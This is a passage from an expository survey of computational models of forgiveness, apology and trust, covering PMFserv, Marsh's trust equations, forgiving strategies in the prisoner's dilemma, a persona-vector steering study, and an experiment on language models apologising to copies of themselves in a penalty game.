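Knight, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2008), in *Transgression and Atonement*, supply the numbers that Vasalou and Pitt left out. They used PMFserv, a program that simulates people with different personalities, values and emotions, to model American soldiers and Arab villagers in an Iraqi village. Whenever a soldier offends a villager, the program records the offender, the victim, the effects and the time. A bank robbery by four people would produce four records, one for each robber, because the getaway driver may be less guilty than those who threatened people with guns.

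The record also stores whether the offence was intentional, whether its effects persist, whether the offender has apologised and whether the observer regards the offence as forgivable. From these entries the program calculates an emotional impact on each observer. In PMFserv the impact is a list of numbers, one for each way of helping or hurting a value such as safety or honesty, but a single number is enough to show the method. The initial impact is

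$$I_0 = \text{base} \oplus \text{relationship} \oplus \text{intent},$$

where $\oplus$ means addition with the result kept between 0 and 1. The base depends on the kind of offence. The relationship term is larger for the victim and the victim's family than for strangers, and the intent term is zero if the offence was unintentional. After $t$ days, the remaining impact is

$$D(t) = \max\Bigl(0,\ \bigl(1 - \tfrac12 r - \tfrac13 s\bigr) I_0 - g\,t\Bigr),$$

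where $r$ is 1 once the effects are gone, $s$ is 1 once the offender has apologised, and both are otherwise 0. The number $g$ is the observer's daily rate of recovery, which is lower for an agent that holds grudges. The observer has forgiven the offender when $D(t)$ reaches zero. If the offence is unforgivable, $g$ is zero.

The structure comes from two psychological studies. Azar, Mullet and Vinsonneau asked people in Lebanon about forgiveness and found that an apology and an end to the offence's effects mattered most, about equally. Intent mattered moderately, whether the offender belonged to the same social group hardly mattered, and the factors combined additively. McCullough, Fincham and Tsang found that the wish to avoid or punish an offender declines linearly over time, at a rate that varies between people but not with the severity of the offence. Knight and colleagues guessed the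 fractions ½ and ⅓ and the rates of recovery.

To apply this rule to the morning delivery, suppose the wrong hour has a base impact of 0.3, being the victim adds 0.2, and intent would add another 0.2. B recovers at 0.05 a day. If A apologises or the effects end, either event occurs on the day of the delivery.

| | A was ignorant of B's type | A knew B's type |
|---|---|---|
| Initial impact | 0.5 | 0.7 |
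| No apology, and the effects persist | 10 days | 14 days |
| Apology only | 6.7 days | 9.3 days |
| Effects removed only | 5 days | 7 days |
| Both | 1.7 days | 2.3 days |

B forgives an A that didn't know its type sooner than one that did, but an apology can outweigh this difference. B takes 9.3 days to forgive an A that knew and apologised, and 10 days to forgive an ignorant A that didn't apologise. If the base and relationship terms already add up to the ceiling of 1, intent adds nothing, so it has no effect for the offences where it might matter most.

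The timing of an apology also has an odd effect. The formula reduces the initial impact whenever the apology comes, so an ignorant A is forgiven after 6.7 days whether it apologises on day one or day six. If A first apologises on day seven, B's remaining impact falls from 0.15 to zero at once. The formula could easily be changed to make an early apology count for more.

For offences that require more than words, PMFserv creates an "atonement object", a list of steps that the offender has to complete. Knight and colleagues give the example of blood money after a killing. Respected mediators hear the victim's family and set the payment, the families shake hands, the victim's family serves bitter coffee as a sign of forgiveness, and the offender's family serves a meal. Once every step is complete, the program treats the offender as having apologised, so the ritual reduces the impact of the killing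 by a third, just as a spoken apology does for a rude remark. Compensation is separate because it doesn't necessarily end the effects of an offence. After a car crash, the insurer may have paid while the victim's arm is still broken.

In this model, B's negative response runs out over time without B deciding anything. Knight and colleagues call this passive forgiveness and contrast it with active forgiveness, which requires a conscious decision. They also call forgiveness effective if the negative emotions subside and ineffective if they don't, so an agent can decide to forgive and still have those emotions. In a study they cite by Wohl, Kuiken and Noels, people who tried to resume a good relationship without ignoring or forgetting the offence tended to see the relationship get worse, and PMFserv has no formula for that case.

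Knight and colleagues expect most villagers to get over a rude remark quickly. They expect villagers to forgive a soldier who searched a home within a few weeks if he apologises and the effects of the search end. If he brought a dog, which many Arabs consider unclean, forgiveness may take several months even then. These results are plausible for the settings the researchers chose, but they did not compare the results with how long real villagers took to forgive.

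### Trust and regret

Stephen Marsh and Pamela Briggs start from trust instead of emotional impact. Their *Examining Trust, Forgiveness and Regret as Computational Concepts* extends Marsh's earlier model of trust, and Marsh explains a version of the equations to students in *And so, to Calculations*. Trust ranges from −1 up to, but not including, +1. An agent relies on another for a task only if its trust exceeds a cooperation threshold, which rises with the task's risk and importance and falls as the other agent's competence increases.

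When the other agent lets it down, the victim first calculates its regret. For B, this is

$$R_B = (\text{what B expected} - \text{what B got}) \times (C + V),$$

where $C$ is the cooperation threshold and $V$ is the importance of the relationship to B. B's trust $T$ in A then falls by

$$\frac{C + T}{\Xi} \times (R_B - R_A).$$

Here $R_A$ is A's regret, and $\Xi$ (the Greek letter xi) is a number that is higher for a more understanding agent. After a waiting time $F$, B adds

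$$\frac{R_A - R_B + V}{F} \times T$$

to its reduced trust, using the level of trust it had before the offence. $F$ measures how unforgiving B is, so an unforgiving agent waits longer and then restores less. It also sets a limit of $-(1-F)$. If trust has fallen below this, B doesn't forgive at all.

Suppose B's trust in A was 0.5 and B's regret is 0.6, with $C = 0.4$, $V = 0.4$, $\Xi = 3$ and $F = 0.5$. If A regrets nothing, trust falls to 0.32. If A's regret is 0.5, trust falls only to 0.47. An A that hasn't heard about B's preference has nothing to regret yet, so at first it loses as much trust as an A that doesn't care. The equations give different results for the two only once A has been informed and can regret what it did.

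The forgiveness step increases the difference. When A's regret is 0.5, B adds 0.3, which raises its trust in A to 0.77, higher than before the offence. Without a cap, A could gain trust by offending B and regretting it convincingly. When A's regret is zero, the amount added is −0.2, so "forgiveness" lowers trust to 0.12. A program should treat a negative amount as a refusal to forgive.

The signs cause another problem if B already distrusted A. With prior trust of −0.5, the remorseless A gains 0.2 trust and the remorseful one loses 0.3, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the sign of the change. B is unlikely to have relied on an agent it distrusted, so this case rarely arises in Marsh's setting. But an agent can offend another that never chose to rely on it, and a system for such agents would need a different formula.

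Marsh would probably not mind these corrections, since he offers his equations as a framework for others to alter. He objects to trust models that are too complicated for their users to understand, and the simplicity of his own equations makes their faults easy to find.

### Where the models get intent

Vasalou and Pitt treat apparent intent as an input, derived from what observers believe about the offender and from the community's ratings. Knight and colleagues also use intent, but the simulation supplies it as a fact. They deliberately leave out cases where an observer blames the wrong agent or misjudges the effects, so B's record is always correct. Marsh and Briggs have no separate input for intent. They use A's regret instead, though Marsh notes that an expression of regret may be insincere.

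None of these models infers what the offender knew, and their sense of "unintentional" doesn't quite fit the morning delivery. Nick's exams count as evidence of low intent, but he knew his work was late and that his teammates would suffer. Knight and colleagues' example of an unintentional offence is a driver who accidentally hits another car, and they add that he may still be responsible because he was negligent. An agent that does exactly what it planned, without knowing what the victim wants, fits neither example.

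B can still use Knight and colleagues' formula if it sets the intent term based on what it has learned about A's knowledge. If B isn't sure, it can weight the term by its probability that A knew. If that probability is 0.5, the initial impact becomes 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, and B forgives A after 12 days, rather than 10 if A didn't know or 14 if it did. B can recalculate the date when it gets more evidence about A's knowledge.

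### How one slip traps two retaliators

In a repeated game, an agent can decide whether to forgive without any account of emotion or fault. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but two players who meet repeatedly can do well by making their cooperation depend on the other's past moves.

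The simplest conditional strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate until one makes a mistake, such as defecting by accident in round two.

| Round | A | B | Payoffs to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Defects by accident | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
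| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |

Each player is now punishing the other for the last punishment, and they take turns defecting until another accident breaks the pattern. Their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5. If the player due to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the player due to cooperate defects by accident, both keep defecting and get 1 each. In the long run, the pair spends equal time in all four combinations of moves and averages 2.25, as if both were tossing coins. This happens however rare the accidents are, because accidents that rarely start a feud also rarely end one.

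An accidental defection does more harm between tit-for-tat players when they move in turn rather than at the same time. A's accidental defection causes B to defect, which causes A to defect, and neither cooperates again until the next accident. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) calculated the loss in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*. In their game, a player can give up 1 point to give the other player 3, and each move has a 5% chance of going wrong. Over 100 rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn an average of 104.5 points each, while two players who always try to cooperate earn 190. In this model, players don't notice their own mistakes, so the player who defected by accident treats the first retaliation as unprovoked.

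### Generous tit-for-tat

An obvious remedy is to let some defections pass. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability $q$. A higher $q$ ends feuds sooner but makes defection more tempting. Write $T$ for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $S$ for cooperating against a defector, so that here $T = 5$, $R = 3$, $P = 1$ and $S = 0$. The rule sets

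$$q = \min\left(1 - \frac{T-R}{R-S},\ \ \frac{R-P}{T-P}\right).$$

The first term comes from considering a player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating. It gains $T - R$ immediately. In the next round it meets retaliation with probability $1 - q$ and gets $S$ instead of $R$. Defecting once doesn't pay if

$$T - R \le (1-q)(R-S).$$

The second term comes from a player who always defects. It gets $T$ whenever the generous player lets a defection pass and $P$ otherwise, so it does no better than a cooperator if

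$$qT + (1-q)P \le R.$$

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first limit is $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$ and the second is $2/4 = 1/2$. The lower limit applies, so the player should forgive one defection in three. At this rate, a partner that defects once gains 2 points and then loses two thirds of 3 points on average, which is also 2. If the player forgave more often, its partner would profit from occasional defections. The calculation assumes that the players care about the next round as much as the current one. An impatient partner would require a lower rate.

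Generosity shortens feuds considerably. After a slip, the victim retaliates with probability 2/3, the other player retaliates for that with probability 2/3, and so on. The expected number of retaliations is

$$\tfrac23 + \bigl(\tfrac23\bigr)^2 + \bigl(\tfrac23\bigr)^3 + \dots = 2.$$

After an accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players would keep retaliating against each other until the next accident. An agent has to choose at random which defections to forgive, since a partner that knew every third defection would be forgiven would save its defections for those rounds.

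### Forgiver

Zagorsky and colleagues looked for strategies that forgive without randomising. They considered all 26 strategies that a machine with one or two internal states can carry out. These include tit-for-tat, always cooperating, always defecting, and "grim", which cooperates until the first defection and then always defects.

One of the 26 is a strategy called Forgiver. It cooperates as long as the other player does. After a defection it defects once, then cooperates again whatever the other player has done in the meantime. If A defects by mistake in a game between two Forgivers that move in turn, B defects once in reply and A defects once in reply to that. B then cooperates and A follows, which ends the retaliation. Two Forgivers earn 174.8 each under the conditions in which tit-for-tat earned 104.5.

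To find out which strategies would spread, Zagorsky and colleagues simulated populations that contained all 26. Strategies that earned more than the average became more common, and the others became rarer. They ran the process from 10,000 random starting mixtures for each of four values of cooperation, always with a cost of 1, and recorded where the population ended up:

| Benefit to the other player | Everyone always defects | Everyone plays grim | A mixture led by Forgiver |
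|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| 3 | 5% | 18% | 77% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 90% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 93% |

The few remaining runs ended in a mixture led by a version of Forgiver that starts by defecting. When the benefit was 3, Forgiver made up 82.6 per cent of the winning mixture. The rest was mostly strategies that end up cooperating unconditionally, with some tit-for-tat.

The table also shows when forgiveness fails. Against a player who always defects, Forgiver cooperates every other move and loses 36.1 points while the defector gains 148.4. Forgiver survives because other Forgivers make up for this, which requires cooperation to be valuable enough. For a very long game with error rate $\varepsilon$, constant defectors cannot invade a population of Forgivers if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds

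$$\frac{2 + \varepsilon - \varepsilon^2}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

When 5 per cent of moves are errors, the ratio must exceed about 2.3. A benefit of 2 is too low, which is consistent with grim's success in the first row.

A simulation of 26 simple strategies cannot show whether a more sophisticated one would displace Forgiver. In *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Pujals (2018) analyse mathematically which strategies, once common, can resist an invasion of a certain size by any finite combination of other strategies. The size they can resist must not shrink to zero as players become more patient and mistakes become rarer. Dal Bó and Pujals prove that no unforgiving strategy, including grim and always defecting, meets this standard. After a mistake, unforgiving players can be stuck with low payoffs for the rest of the game, and the more patient they are,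 the greater their disadvantage relative to players who forgive.

Some strategies do have the property. Dal Bó and Pujals prove it for win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. If two players use this strategy and A defects by mistake, A gets 5 and keeps defecting, while B gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperating. The proof assumes that mistakes are sufficiently rare. Dal Bó and Pujals also acknowledge that win-stay, lose-shift has little support from experiments with people.

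However, this strategy does badly in Zagorsky and colleagues' game. When players move in turn, a pair that uses it doesn't recover from a slip, and each earns only 106.5. This matters for agents that take turns, such as a courier who delivers and a customer who then responds, because a rule that works for simultaneous moves may keep them in conflict.

Win-stay, lose-shift also shows how little "forgiving" can mean in this literature, where it means cooperating again after a defection. A player using the strategy will keep exploiting an unconditional cooperator after a single accidental defection, because the payoff of 5 counts as a win. The strategies in these games keep no record of fault, so forgiving and forgetting are indistinguishable in them. Forgiver differs from grim only in having a way out of the state in which it defects.

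### Why ignorance needs a different rule

The mistakes in these games are slips, in which a player knows what the other wants and intends to provide it, but fails. Each slip is independent of the last, so the next move will probably be right even if nobody does anything about it. By contrast, an A that doesn't know B's type carries out its plan perfectly, and will come in the morning every time until it learns that type.

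Suppose B applies the one-in-three rule to deliveries. After a morning delivery, it lets A choose the next hour with probability 1/3 and otherwise refuses the next parcel, which gives both agents 0. The right response depends on what went wrong:

- If A knows B's type, cares about B, and comes in the morning by accident 5 per cent of the time, letting it choose again is worth 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × (−4) = 1.7 to B. By refusing two times in three, B gives up about 1.1 on average after every slip.
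- If A is ignorant, letting it choose again gives B −4 with certainty. By accepting one time in three, B loses about 1.3 on average after every offence.

So at the fixed rate, B forgives slips too rarely and ignorance too often, and no other fixed rate would suit both. Refusing more parcels may not help an ignorant A either, because A could conclude either that the morning was the problem or that B was out or had ordered from someone else. A message that names the right hour makes the next delivery from a considerate A worth 1.7 again, so B has good reason to accept it.

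B can often tell from repetition whether A slipped or is ignorant. Suppose that after one morning delivery B thinks the two equally likely. A second morning delivery is certain if A is ignorant but has a probability of only 0.05 if A slipped, so seeing one raises the probability of ignorance to 1/1.05, or about 0.95. B should send the message after the first offence if sending it takes very little effort, and otherwise no later than the second.

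Forgiving at a limited rate is still useful after A has acknowledged the message. A can no longer plead ignorance, but it can pretend that its morning deliveries are slips, and a selfish A would take advantage if B forgave every slip. B should therefore inform A first and limit its forgiveness afterwards. The rate of one in three is for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so B should calculate its own rate from the payoffs of deliveries.

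### Steering a language model towards forgiveness

A designer can program Forgiver in a few lines, but an agent that runs on a language model gets its tendency to forgive from training. The designer can use the prompt to ask the model to be more forgiving. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, tried to change the tendency inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Sun and Zhang looked for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to forgiveness.

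They worked with Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. They gave it dilemmas together with instructions either to offer second chances or to stress accountability, and recorded its activations as it processed the answers. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how forgiving each answer was, and Sun and Zhang kept only the pairs where the ratings matched the instructions. The average difference between the activations for forgiving and unforgiving answers is the "persona vector" $x$. To steer the model, they added a multiple of this vector to its activations at layer 20 of 28 while it was writing:

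$$\tilde a = a + \beta x.$$

A positive $\beta$ should make the model more forgiving, and a negative $\beta$ should make it less forgiving. The researchers kept $\beta$ between −3 and 3 because stronger steering of the same kind had made the model incoherent in their tests on altruism.

Sun and Zhang tested the vector with eight short scenarios, which they built from five games:

- In the trust game, the model has $100 and decides how much to send to another agent. The amount triples, and the other agent decides how much to return. Last time it returned nothing. In one scenario it has apologised, and in another it has not.
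- In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the other agent has defected before. It has either just done so for the first time, apologised, or cooperated in the last two rounds to show good will.
- In the punishment game, the other agent has taken $15 more than its share, and the model can pay $5 to make it lose $15.
- In the partner game, the model chooses between an agent that returned a fair share in eight of its last ten games and one that did so in two, and then decides how much to invest.
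- In the allocation game, the model divides $100 between an agent that has returned half of the tripled investment and one that has returned nothing.

The rating model judged the answers more forgiving under positive steering in every game, but in the trust, punishment and partner games, the steered model's choices became less forgiving as $\beta$ increased. In the trust game without steering, its answers tended to express sympathy for the other agent's difficulties and consider what it could gain by investing. With strong steering, it wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious amount of around $30. The rating model rated these answers very forgiving, although the other agent got less money than it did without steering.

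Negative steering was less predictable. It strongly affected ratings in the trust game but had hardly any effect when the model had to choose or compare partners. In some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, it made the answers seem more forgiving.

Sending a cautious $30 could still be compatible with forgiveness. Someone who forgives a betrayal doesn't have to hand over everything again, and Sun and Zhang's description of the trait includes being willing to restore trust, which can happen gradually. The amount sent may therefore measure trust more than forgiveness. But this doesn't explain why the steered model's choices also became less forgiving in the punishment game, where a forgiving agent would presumably be less willing to pay to hurt the offender.

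The partner game has a different weakness. The less reliable agent had cheated other players, not the model. If only victims have standing to forgive, the model's refusal to deal with that agent is a sensible choice of partner and not evidence about forgiveness. As Sun and Zhang describe them, the scenarios also include no reason for the other agent's defecting or keeping the money. The experiment therefore cannot show whether steering would make a model more willing to excuse ignorance in particular or more lenient in general.

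Sun and Zhang tested only one small model, and newer or larger ones may respond differently. They used GPT-4.1-mini both to select the examples for the vector and to judge the results, so any bias it has could have affected both. Most of their scenarios also describe past interactions instead of having the model take part in them, so the model never faced consequences for forgiving too easily.

A separate vector for expecting forgiveness from others changed the model's predictions of whether another agent would forgive it more reliably than the original vector did. This suggests that the model represents forgiving others and expecting their forgiveness partly separately. A designer might therefore make an agent more forgiving without making it assume that others will forgive its own offences. The designer would have to check the agent's choices as well as its words, because an agent may write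 warmly about second chances and still send $30.

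## Apology and compensation

Knight and colleagues' program reduces the impact of an offence by the same fraction whatever the apology contains. Real apologies vary a great deal, and an offender that acted in ignorance needs to include different things in its apology from one that acted out of greed.

An apology is a message in which the offender acknowledges an offence. It usually also explains what caused the offence and commits the offender to acting differently, and sometimes a payment comes with it. *AI Apology* divides apologies more finely, into twelve components taken from research on apologies between people. In the delivery example, they could look like this:

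| Component | What A says or does |
|---|---|
| Cue | "Sorry" |
| Responsibility | "I chose the hour" |
| Affirmation | "My morning delivery cost you sleep" |
| Explanation | "I thought you were probably a morning type" |
| Moral admission | "I should have asked" |
| Regret | "I wish I had come in the evening" |
| Reform | "I'll come in the evening from now on" |
| Repair | "Your next delivery is free" |
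| Petition | "Please forgive me" |
| Dialogue | A asks whether any other hours are bad, and takes in the reply |
| Engagement | A's wording shows concern for B |
| Demonstration | A comes in the evening |

Few apologies need all twelve elements. For example, an offender can leave out the explanation if the victim has no use for it, and can show regret through its manner instead of stating it. The review acknowledges that it cannot define regret precisely.

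If the offender acted out of ignorance, its affirmation shows whether it now understands what was wrong. If B complained about the delivery time and A apologises for a dented box, B learns that A has misunderstood the complaint. In its explanation, A states the false belief it acted on, which B can check against its logs. The explanation also tells B what needs to change. A needs to know the right hour if it thought B preferred mornings, or another route if its evening road was closed. A then states how it will reform, and B can compare this with the next delivery. A moral admission is appropriate only if A could have asked B beforehand.

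*AI Apology* also lists what a system must be able to do to apologise: detect the offence (unless somebody reports it), attribute the fault, explain what happened and adapt its behaviour. An ignorant offender usually can't detect the offence, because by its own estimate it did the right thing. B therefore has to tell A about the offence before A can apologise. A detailed apology can then also serve as the acknowledgement that B needs.

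### Why a free apology proves little

In an apology, A also makes a claim about its intentions, which B has less reason to believe. Suppose A and B are playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A has defected, B has stopped cooperating, and both now get 1 per round. If B accepts an apology, it will cooperate until A defects again. Each round is followed by another with probability 0.9, so ten more rounds remain on average.

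B thinks A is equally likely to be one of two types. A reformed A would cooperate from now on, which would give it 3 per round instead of 1 and a total gain of 20. An opportunist would defect in the next round and get 5 instead of 1, after which B would stop cooperating again. Its total gain would be 4. What B can infer from an apology depends on its price:

| Price of the apology | Reformed A's net gain | Opportunist's net gain | Who apologises | Probability that an apologising A is reformed |
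|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4 | Both | 0.5 |
| 3 | 17 | 1 | Both | 0.5 |
| 6 | 14 | −2 | Only the reformed A | 1 |
| 25 | −5 | −21 | Neither | – |

An apology that requires A to give up nothing doesn't change B's belief, because both types of A send one. Requiring A to give up 3 doesn't change it either, and leaves the reformed A worse off. Requiring any amount between 4 and 20 lets B tell the two types apart.

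If A gives 6 points to B, the transfer compensates B and the pair's total stays the same. If A destroys the 6 points instead, B gets the same evidence, but the pair's total falls by 6.

A price tests only A's intentions. A considerate A that is still wrong about B's type would willingly pay 6 and then offend again.

### The price at which apology sustains cooperation

In the two-type example, B's rule for accepting apologies is fixed, but evolutionary models also let the victims' strategies change. *Conditions for the Evolution of Apology and Forgiveness* (Lenaerts, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2016) describes simulated populations of 100 agents that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Before a game, an agent can propose that both players commit to cooperating throughout. The proposer pays 0.25 to set up the agreement, and a player that breaks it owes 4 to the other player. Players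 sometimes make the opposite move from the one they intended, so they can break an agreement by accident.

A strategy specifies whether the agent proposes, accepts or refuses agreements, how it plays while an agreement holds, and how it plays if there is no agreement or one has failed. Strategies that earn more tend to spread.

In the first version of the model, agents could not apologise. The most successful strategy was to propose an agreement, cooperate, and, after a breach, take revenge by defecting for the rest of the game. At every error rate, permanent revenge did better than switching to tit-for-tat. Lenaerts and colleagues think this would be a bad way for software agents to behave, because their human users would have to keep settling the resulting disputes.

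In the second version, an agent that broke an agreement could apologise at a price. The victim could then forgive it and continue the agreement, instead of collecting the compensation and taking revenge. With one move in ten going wrong, the outcome depended on the price:

- Below about 1, the population filled with agents that entered agreements, defected and apologised over and over. There was less cooperation than with revenge alone.
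- Above about 1, agents that proposed agreements and apologised for their mistakes became much more common. There was more cooperation than with revenge alone.
- When the price was too high, revenge was again the better strategy.

Lenaerts and colleagues point out that the threshold is close to the cost of cooperating, which is 1 in their game. An agent that defects and apologises in every round avoids that cost but pays the price of an apology, so it comes out ahead only if the price is lower than the cost. By the same reasoning, a price above 2 in the two-type example, the difference between 5 and 3, would make cooperating better than defecting and apologising every time. The price had to exceed 4 for the opportunist because it was never going to cooperate, so its alternative earned 1 per round rather than 3.

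The model doesn't distinguish intentional offences from accidents, as Lenaerts and colleagues acknowledge, and it doesn't include offences committed out of ignorance. An agent that misunderstood the agreement would break it in every round and pay compensation each time. To its partner, it would look like a deliberate cheat that was doing unusually badly. A system that relied on compensation alone would therefore drive out considerate but ignorant agents unless somebody told them what they were doing wrong.

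### Guilt and apologies that are hard to fake

Apologies that demand large sacrifices also burden honest offenders. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, discusses this problem in connection with guilt. Guilt is a puzzle for evolutionary theory because it makes people do things that harm them, such as paying reparations, accepting punishment and even punishing themselves. O'Connor argues that these sacrifices help guilty people repair their relationships. Such an apology is more worthwhile for somebody who wants to return to a long period of cooperation than for somebody who plans to offend again at once and would soon have to make another.

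An apology that requires little sacrifice can also work if it is hard to fake. The economist Robert Frank suggested that moral emotions evolved as hard-to-fake signals. On his account, other people can safely forgive you if they can see that you feel guilty. But guilt, unlike anger or fear, has no characteristic facial expression or posture, so nobody can reliably tell by looking whether someone feels guilty.

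O'Connor and Sarita Rosenstock modelled apologies that combine cost with expressions of guilt. If an apology relies on cost alone, the cost must be so high that apologetic strategies are unlikely to evolve, though they can survive once common. If expressions of guilt are even slightly trustworthy, the necessary cost is considerably lower and apology is more likely to evolve.

B may be able to inspect A's plan for the next round, which is better evidence than a human face. In the two-type example, suppose this check exposes an opportunist half the time. If B keeps the payment when it rejects an apology, the opportunist expects to gain only 2 from apologising, before subtracting the payment, so the payment needs to exceed 2 instead of 4. If the check always worked, no payment would be needed.

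### Words and penance between people

*When Talk Is Not Cheap* (Bottom, Gibson and colleagues, 2002) tested whether people cooperate more after an apology with a payment than after words alone. In the experiment, 225 students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for a chance to win $10. They thought they were playing another student, but their partner was a computer program. Each player got 3.6 points if both cooperated and 0.03 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 4 points and the other got none.

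The program cooperated for either 5 or 15 rounds and then defected. It then sent some students a message saying that it hadn't meant to defect and that the experimenter had taken the wrong card. It sent others a message saying that it had defected on purpose, to do a little better for itself. After several more defections, the program apologised and suggested a return to cooperation. It either offered nothing more, offered to let the student defect against it for one or two rounds, or offered to do whatever the student asked.

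The experimenter then announced that only five rounds remained. Purely self-interested players would defect in all of them, so Bottom and colleagues used cooperation in these rounds to measure how well the apology had worked.

| What came with the apology | Cooperative choices in the last five rounds | Students who cooperated in the last round | Students who never cooperated in the last five |
|---|---|---|---|
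| Nothing more | 2.16 | 24% | 40% |
| One round of penance | 3.50 | 36% | 11% |
| Two rounds of penance | 3.32 | 47% | 15% |
| An open offer ("What can I do to get you to cooperate again?") | 3.85 | 53% | 0% |

Penance worked better than words alone, but two rounds of it were not significantly better than one. Neither amount made up for what the students had lost. When the program let them name the penance, they asked for less than they had lost. This suggests that they cared more about whether their partner would make any sacrifice than about its size. The signalling argument also predicts a threshold, but one that depends on the gain from offending again. The experiment used only one set of payoffs, so it did not test that dependence.

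The wording of the open offer mattered. In its original form ("What will it take for you to cooperate again?"), 26 of 43 students named no penance, and those 26 averaged only 1.15 cooperative choices. Bottom and colleagues thought the question seemed to shift responsibility to the victim, so they tried the version in the table on 40 new students.

The admission and the denial worked equally well when the program offered a fixed penance or none. With open offers, the result depended on how long the pair had cooperated before the breach. After 5 rounds of cooperation, students who read the admission made 3.60 cooperative choices and those who read the denial made 2.32. After 15 rounds, students who read the denial made more cooperative choices, 3.20 compared with 2.48, though this difference was not significant. Many students thought the story about the wrong card was a lie.

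The excuse in that story is that it was an accident, but B would have similar doubts about "I didn't know". A new partner should therefore send evidence with its excuse, such as a log of what it believed.

Bottom and colleagues also conclude that words alone had a positive effect. The evidence for this is weaker because every student received an apology. The researchers could compare the group that got only words with the game-theoretic prediction of no cooperation, but not with a group that got no apology. They had also given all the students a text on the benefits of cooperation before the game.

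### Apologies between language models

The study of language models in *From Apology to Action*, from November 2026, uses a similar game. It covers Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3, each playing against a copy of itself. The game gives penalties instead of rewards. A model that defects against a cooperator gets no penalty, and the cooperator gets 10. The other penalties came in three versions:

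| | Conventional | Mild | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 each | 2 each | 5 each |
| Both defect | 6 each | 8 each | 8 each |

The researchers told both models how the first round had ended rather than having them play it, so that every outcome could be tested equally often. Each model then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words and picked a reason, such as remorse or repairing trust. After seeing each other's messages and reasons, the models chose their next moves.

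In 480 games, the models were told only the latest outcome. In another 7,680, they were also told how an earlier round had ended and who had apologised after it. In a further 480, again without information about an earlier round, an apologising model could take over some of its partner's penalty points as compensation.

#### Who apologised

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected, whether or not their partner had defected too, and rarely when they had cooperated. Claude was less consistent. In the games without history or compensation, it apologised in 17 of 30 cases after exploiting its partner (defecting while the partner cooperated) and in 6 of 30 after being exploited. It sometimes apologised even after mutual cooperation, but only in the harsh version. Mistral apologised in all 30 cases after exploiting its partner and in all 30 after being exploited.

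History affected Claude most. After exploiting its partner, Claude apologised about 70 per cent of the time if both had apologised in the earlier round, but 23 per cent if only Claude had. Gemini's apologies depended almost entirely on the latest outcome.

#### What they did next

The next table shows how often each model cooperated after apologising, and how often its partner did. It combines the games with and without history, but leaves out those with compensation.

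| | Apologiser cooperated after exploiting its partner | Partner cooperated | Apologiser cooperated after mutual defection | Partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

After exploiting its partner, Claude cooperated 73 per cent of the time if it apologised and 41 per cent if it didn't. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated less often if it apologised (49 per cent) than if it didn't (94 per cent). GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised so regularly after defecting that there are few cases without an apology to compare. Both nearly always kept their word, but copies of Gemini that had been exploited defected more than half the time.

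The models' stated reasons were little help in predicting what happened next. In the games with history, when a model had exploited its partner and said its reason was to repair trust, both agents cooperated next in about 74 per cent of Claude's games but only 23 per cent of Mistral's.

#### When they paid

Once compensation was possible, all four models apologised every time they had exploited their partner, but they differed in whether they paid. These are the results for the apologies with a payment:

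| | Paid | Average payment | Payer cooperated next | Partner cooperated next | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

After mutual defection, only Mistral gave compensation. It gave an average of 2 points in all 30 games, and both agents cooperated next in 8 of them. No model gave any compensation when it had cooperated.

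The best sign that payment can matter comes from Gemini. When Gemini exploited its partner and then paid, the partner cooperated in all 8 games. When Gemini apologised without paying, it still cooperated every time, but its partner cooperated in only 4 of 22 games. With Claude, however, both agents cooperated in 9 of the 16 games without a payment and only 3 of the 14 with one. The models chose when to pay, so neither comparison shows whether payment made the difference.

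Most of the payments were probably too small to test the signalling argument, so Claude's and Mistral's results do not refute it. A model that expects mutual defection can save 6 points in the conventional version, and 8 in the other two, by persuading its partner to cooperate and then defecting. The average payments were between 3.5 and 5 points, although the rules allowed up to 10 after exploitation. The experiment also ended after the next move, and the payments changed only the penalties shown to the models, so it is unclear whether the models treated the payments as a real loss.

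#### Apologies from exploited models

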